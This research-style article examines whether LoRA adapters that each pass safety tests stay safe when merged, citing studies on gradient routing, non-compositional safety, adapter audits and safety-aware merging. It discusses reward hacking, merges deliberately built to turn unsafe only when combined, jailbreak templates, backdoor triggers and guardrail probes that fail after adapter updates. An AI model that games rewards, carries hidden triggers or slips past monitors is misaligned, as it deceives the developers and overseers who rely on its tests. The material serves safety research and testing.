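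The forum post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to produce absorption in two LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B without flagging any answers during training. The author started one adapter in a direction associated with hacking and the other in the opposite direction. Deleting the hacking adapter after training cut hacking from 52.9% to 19.5%. But with the starting directions reversed, the remaining adapter hacked at a similar rate of 22%, though this test used only 32 prompts. Most of the drop may therefore come from deleting half the added weights, not from absorption.

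### Clean practice and shared skills

GRAFT needs a way to train the kept adapter alone, and a realistic environment with no opportunity to hack may be hard to find. Leaving out the anchor updates made no significant difference in the number puzzles, but in the toy environments it reduced performance on the intended task to nearly zero in two cases and below the untrained model's level in a third. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks, where developers can check that hacking is impossible.

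GRAFT also can't teach a skill that the model never tries. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to copy the unsorted list on every prompt, because copying earned a reward on many of them. The kept adapter then had no correctly sorted lists to learn from. A penalty did slightly better, because it pushed the model to try something else.

Ward and colleagues also tested GRAFT under favorable conditions. They chose environments where penalties were known to fail and used monitors with simple, fixed blind spots. They did not test language models as monitors in reinforcement learning, and every reinforcement learning task ended after a single answer.

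A harder problem arises when the unwanted behavior and the wanted skill rely on the same features. Unflagged honest answers update both adapters, so the adapter that the developer deletes can contain part of the skill. Ward and colleagues saw signs of this when they changed the format of the programming tests. In four of five new formats, the combined model hacked about as rarely as the original, so there was little hacking to remove, but deleting the adapter still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

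Knowledge can overlap in the same way. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model, it also got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, falling to the level an ordinary model reaches with 38% less computation. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. It has not applied Roland and colleagues' method to any of its Claude models.

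## What testing adapters one at a time can guarantee

Deleting a removable adapter leaves one adapter on a known base model, which a developer can test directly. People who combine adapters from many sources would like an equally simple check. They would test each adapter once, approve those that pass, and let anyone combine the approved ones. This depends on a claim about modular safety:

If the base model θ₀ passes a test, and θ₀ + ΔWᵢ passes it for every adapter i, then θ₀ + α₁ΔW₁ + … + αₙΔWₙ passes it for every permitted choice of the strengths α₁ to αₙ.

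Setting a strength to zero leaves that adapter out, so the claim covers every subset of the adapters.

Software engineers can sometimes prove that parts of a program checked separately are safe together. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves this for modules that respect their safety interfaces, which state formally what each module assumes and what it guarantees in return. Adapters have no such interfaces between them, because they add to the same weight matrices and act on the same activations.

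Approving adapters one at a time can then fail as a matter of logic. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof for AI agents, and the same reasoning applies to adapters. Suppose M₁ and M₂ are medical adapters, and L₁ and L₂ are legal adapters. M₁ is safe with L₂, and M₂ is safe with L₁, but M₁ is unsafe with L₁. A list of approved adapters that allows both safe pairs must include all four adapters, so it also allows the unsafe pair. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) similarly proves that two agents that are harmless alone can together reach a forbidden goal that requires one ability from each. These proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur with real adapters.

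The claim becomes plausible only with further assumptions:

- The mixing weights are fixed in advance.
- Each adapter is inert outside its own domain, meaning that it leaves the model's behavior there unchanged.
- The adapters don't share a harmful effect that could build up.
- The tests cover both the adapters' own subjects and unrelated prompts.

If every adapter were inert outside its domain and the domains didn't overlap, at most one adapter would act on any prompt, as weight disentanglement requires. Testing that adapter alone would then show how the merged model behaves on that prompt. Real adapters are at best approximately inert outside their domains, so small effects that they share also matter.

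### More combinations than anyone can test

Twenty adapters can form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more (2²⁰ possible sets, minus the empty set and the 20 single adapters). Sampling 400 answers for each combination, as Saxena did for each condition, would take about 419 million answers.

If each adapter in a merge can have any of five mixing weights, the 190 pairs become 4,750 different models, and the total number of combinations grows to about 3.7 quadrillion.

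Testing every pair is feasible but can miss harm that appears only when three components are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) looked for such harm among updates to the components of AI agents, using only sets of three updates that had passed individually and in every pair. Combining all three caused a safety violation in 15 of 138 sets on one benchmark and 3 of 578 on another.

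Those rates may not apply to adapters, but adapters can fail in the same way. Two adapters that have no effect alone can together push a unit past its threshold, and so can three that have no effect in pairs. If the threshold is 1 and each adapter adds 0.4 to the unit's input, any two reach only 0.8, but all three reach 1.2.

A mathematical bound could replace some of this testing. Song and Zheng give one for an equal mix of two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

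loss of the mix − average loss of the two models ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. If the measure of harm is smooth and L is known to be small, someone could certify the mix without running it. But L is hard to establish for a large language model, and the bound applies only to the prompts used to define the loss.

### How well the assumptions hold

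Some systems change the mixing weights with every request. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a pool of 260 adapters. It runs the request once with every adapter attached, measures how strongly each responds in the model's last block, and combines the 20 that respond most strongly, weighting each by its response. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ possible sets of 20, so users will mostly get combinations that nobody has tested.

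On eight reasoning tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 27.3% to 38.3%, but its score for counting objects fell from 35.3% to 27.3%. The system also selects adapters by the strength of their response, which does not measure safety. It could often choose an adapter that responds strongly to every prompt.

Ordinary adapters can affect a model's answers outside the domains they were trained for. In *When to Adapt* (2026), a standard LoRA adapter trained for another domain cut accuracy on a set of legal tasks from 71.9% to 44.7%. When the adapter was trained with a much lower learning rate, accuracy fell only to 68.5%. These results show that the adapter affected answers to legal prompts, although the effect was a loss of skill rather than a leaked trait.

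Two misaligned adapters keep most of their broad misalignment when merged, but a tester would have rejected both before merging. The modular claim is only about adapters that pass testing, so the worrying case is a harmful effect that both adapters share but that is too weak to notice in either one alone.

The earlier model of prompts with thresholds shows how this could happen. Suppose the thresholds again have a mean of 4 and a spread of 1, and two adapters each push the model toward misaligned answers by 1.5.

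- Alone, each produces misaligned answers to Φ(1.5 − 4) = 0.6% of prompts. A tester who reads 100 answers has a 54% chance of seeing none.
- Added at full strength, the two supply a push of 3, and the rate rises to Φ(3 − 4) = 16%.
- In an equal mix, the push stays at 1.5 and the rate at 0.6%.

Averaging thus prevents the shared effect from building up, while a plain sum does not.

An attacker could also exploit the gap. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, 2026) built models that pass safety tests alone but become unsafe when merged.

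Tests often cover too little, even when the adapters are harmless. General questions can miss narrow harm, which outlasts broad misalignment when an adapter is merged with benign ones. Fixed questions can also miss weaknesses that an attacker would find. Ma and colleagues merged a math adapter into two chat models that looked about equally safe on ordinary harmful requests, then tried six public jailbreak templates, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The Qwen merges gave harmful answers to 66–76% of requests, compared with 22–24% for the Llama merges.

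Qwen's weakness existed before merging. Under a different, automated attack, the unmerged model's rate of harmful answers rose from 24% to 48%. A fragile base model would therefore have passed a modular test of fixed requests before anyone attached an adapter.

Safety monitors need testing along with the adapters, because an adapter and a monitor that each work alone can fail together. Some developers use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and flags harmful requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) fitted probes to a model, then updated the model with LoRA without refitting the probes. Adapters trained on safety data disrupted the probes more than an adapter trained on general instructions did. The study's tentative explanation is that safety training moved the activations for harmless prompts toward the side that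 the probe labels harmful.

### What audits of public adapters find

The modular claim also assumes that the tester has the right adapter for the right base. *Audit Before You Merge*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, checked whether each adapter's configuration file named exactly the intended base model and whether its weight change was larger than a minimum size. Of 80 public adapters found by searching for two popular models, only 6 passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base and 11 had almost no weight change.

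Many of the adapters with the "wrong" base would work on the version they were made for, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that most public adapters are broken. But a user who picks adapters from search results can easily get one that doesn't fit their base model.

Adding one adapter trained for the wrong base model to a merge of four sound ones cut accuracy on school math problems from 61.5% to 38.1%. Adding an adapter that barely changed the weights made hardly any difference.

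A quick test of behavior missed the mismatched adapter, which changed the model's next-token probabilities by 0.10 on ten short prompts, well within the range of 0.01 to 0.42 for the sound adapters. The base model's name in the configuration file revealed the mismatch. Neither check tests for harmful behavior, so an adapter with a backdoor could pass both.

An adapter's label is also a poor guide to its effects. The math adapter in the same audit lowered accuracy on school math from 70.7% to 66.0%. Its one-point gain on a hard math test was within the margin of error.

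Zou (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, found a larger mismatch. An adapter trained to follow instructions raised the score on a numeric benchmark from 13.3% to 63.2%. On a strict instruction-following test, the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied fell from 25.0% to 14.3%. The scores on that test are consistent with only 28 prompts, so the fall could be chance. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger, since the numeric gain exceeded the instruction gain on average across five training runs. However, the pattern was absent in one other model and setting, and the adapter did improve on a broader instruction benchmark.

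A tester who trusts the labels might therefore examine the wrong domain. Platforms' screening may also not cover harm from combining adapters. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which develops a way to detect adapters trained on child sexual abuse material, explicitly excludes harm from composing or merging adapters.

### Training an adapter to do nothing elsewhere

Developers can train adapters to be inert outside their domains instead of hoping that they are. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, did this for adapters that let authorized professionals ask about one sensitive subject that the model would normally refuse to discuss. They trained each adapter in a single block of the model with the loss

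‖adapted activation − (original activation + y · shift)‖²

The adapter learns to shift the activation on prompts about the authorized subject (y = 1) and to reproduce the original activation on all other prompts (y = 0). To find the most useful counterexamples, Tan and colleagues trained briefly on random prompts that the model should still refuse, then selected those whose refusals had weakened most.

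Each adapter mainly affected its target subject but also had some effect outside it. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused requests on three specialist subjects and a set of general harmful requests.

| Authorized subject | Chemical security | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemical security | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
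| Biosecurity | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

The chemistry adapter also weakened refusals about biology, a related subject. The cybersecurity adapter reduced refusals of general harmful requests by 14 points.

Small effects like these can build up in a merge. For an activation h entering one weight matrix, let εᵢ be the length of ΔWᵢh, the change made by adapter i. If h is outside every adapter's domain, Tan and colleagues show that

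‖ΔW₁h + … + ΔW_N h‖ ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_N

Suppose 20 adapters each change the output by 2% of its length. If the changes are perpendicular, they add up to √20 × 2%, or about 9%. If they all point the same way, which might happen if the adapters share a tendency toward recklessness, they add up to 40%. The bound applies to one matrix with a fixed input, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the whole model's behavior. A low training loss also doesn't guarantee that εᵢ is small on new prompts.

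Counterexamples matter most for subjects related to the one an adapter is trained to allow. When Tan and colleagues left one subject out of the counterexamples, refusals on distant subjects usually held. But when they trained an adapter to allow hate speech and left out disinformation, refusals on related subjects weakened. When they merged in adapters for hate speech and disinformation, refusals on those subjects fell to 6.6% and 12.2%, and they report that refusals on other subjects held. This is encouraging evidence for merging a few such adapters, but it doesn't show that merging 20 would work as well.

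An adapter can be made inert in a stronger sense along chosen directions. *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) selects activation directions that matter to earlier tasks and suppresses a new adapter's response along them. The simplest protection of this kind replaces BAx with BA(x − UUᵀx), where the columns of U are the protected directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors. The new adapter's output is then zero for any input made up entirely of those directions, including untested ones. An input with some component outside them can still activate the adapter.

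*When to Adapt* instead activates its adapter only at short word sequences typical of the adapter's domain. On medical exam questions, different parts of the adapter were active at 60 to 72% of token positions. Off-domain performance held up much better than with ordinary LoRA. But a larger model gained 4.9 points on one legal task, possibly because legal text contained some of the adapter's word sequences. Such overlap could also spread a bad trait to text outside the adapter's domain.

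### One adapter per request

Sending each request to a single adapter avoids merging. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026) divides its training data into domains, trains a separate adapter for each on a frozen base, and uses a router to choose among them. Because the base is frozen, adding an adapter doesn't change the others.

Running only one adapter at a time gives the strongest guarantee of any remedy here, because it removes interactions between adapters' weights. With 20 adapters, that means testing 20 models instead of more than a million possible combinations.

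The guarantee doesn't cover the router. If a question about a difficult spouse mentions an illness, the router may send it to the medical adapter, which may give bad advice about marriage as well as medicine. A careful tester would try every adapter on every domain, which means 400 pairs for 20 adapters with one domain each. Adding an adapter can also change which requests reach the old ones. In a long conversation, one adapter's bad advice can become part of the next adapter's prompt.

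Routing also loses some of the benefit of merging. A question about suing a doctor may need both medical and legal skills, and a single adapter may have only one of them.

### Safety-aware merging

Safety-aware merging methods are meant to preserve refusals. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safety-aligned model. Its results depended on the merge rule. Linear merging and DARE gave similar results, while TIES improved safety in one experiment but reduced performance in the others, and in some cases increased harmfulness.

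Ma and colleagues propose estimating which directions in the weights carry refusals, then removing the part of a new weight change that lies along them. This repairs much of the damage from a weight change made to remove refusals, while keeping the adapter's skill. It doesn't help if a benign adapter weakens refusals in some other way or if the base model is already fragile. They recommend using the method to decide which merges need the most testing, not to replace testing.

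Merge rules that account for the geometry of weight changes don't isolate adapters either. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) gave each domain its own adapter and merged only those that a user had permission to access. Averaging the adapters' directions separately from their sizes did no better than plain averaging. This is weak evidence because the merged models answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the factual questions correctly under either rule. But a statistical test could partly distinguish questions inside a model's domains from those outside, and the researchers warn against treating the system as strict isolation.

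These methods can lower the risk of a merge, but none guarantees that the merged model will pass a test it hasn't taken.

### Testing the exact combination

Testing the merged model itself requires the fewest assumptions because it covers the actual mixing weights, any shared effects and any interactions between three or more adapters. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes a merge only if the other components share the audited behavior, which nobody can assume about independently trained adapters.

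Even if a model gives no misaligned answers in 400 independent trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of misaligned answers is below about 0.75%. That bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Fifty answers to each of eight questions provide much less information about other questions than about those eight. The test would probably never include an unknown backdoor trigger.

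The test should therefore include general questions, questions from each adapter's domain, the prompt formats used in training, and attacks designed to bypass refusals. It should also include any monitor that will run alongside the model. Changing the base version, an adapter, the mixing weights or the merge rule creates a new model, so the old result no longer applies.

A company that releases one merged model can manage this work. A platform that lets users choose their own combinations can't test them all in advance. It could restrict users to tested combinations, use only one adapter per request, or accept that some combinations will be untested.

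### The case for ordinary merges

Most people who merge adapters want to combine useful skills, such as math and coding, not hidden attacks or models trained to give dangerous advice. There are good reasons to expect that a merge of useful skills will usually be about as safe as its base model.

If the mixing weights add up to 1 and the adapters' effects roughly add, the merged model's push toward a bad answer is a weighted average of the adapters' separate pushes, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Averaging adapters that all pass a test comfortably should therefore usually produce a model that passes it. The interactions measured between adapters are mostly small, which partly supports this limited version of the modular claim.

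The direct evidence is also fairly reassuring for strongly aligned models. Adding a math adapter did not make Ma and colleagues' Llama model more harmful, and under the automated attack it gave harmful answers at most 12% of the time. Benign adapters or models also tend to dilute one another's faults when combined. Hu and colleagues merged chat models with their pretrained versions and tested the results for hazardous knowledge. Qwen's score stayed between 60% and 62% at every mixing weight, so merging did not seem to release dangerous knowledge, but it made the model's language more toxic.

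The argument is weaker for models whose refusals are already fragile, as Mistral's were, and for adapters merged by plain addition, because small effects they share can add up. It also depends on knowing where the adapters came from.

Even where it holds, "usually safe" describes only a typical merge. If one in a thousand combinations of 20 adapters were unsafe, there would still be more than a thousand unsafe models, and testing the 20 adapters alone might not identify any of them. Someone deploying a single merge of well-understood adapters will probably get a safe model, and can test that model with little effort.
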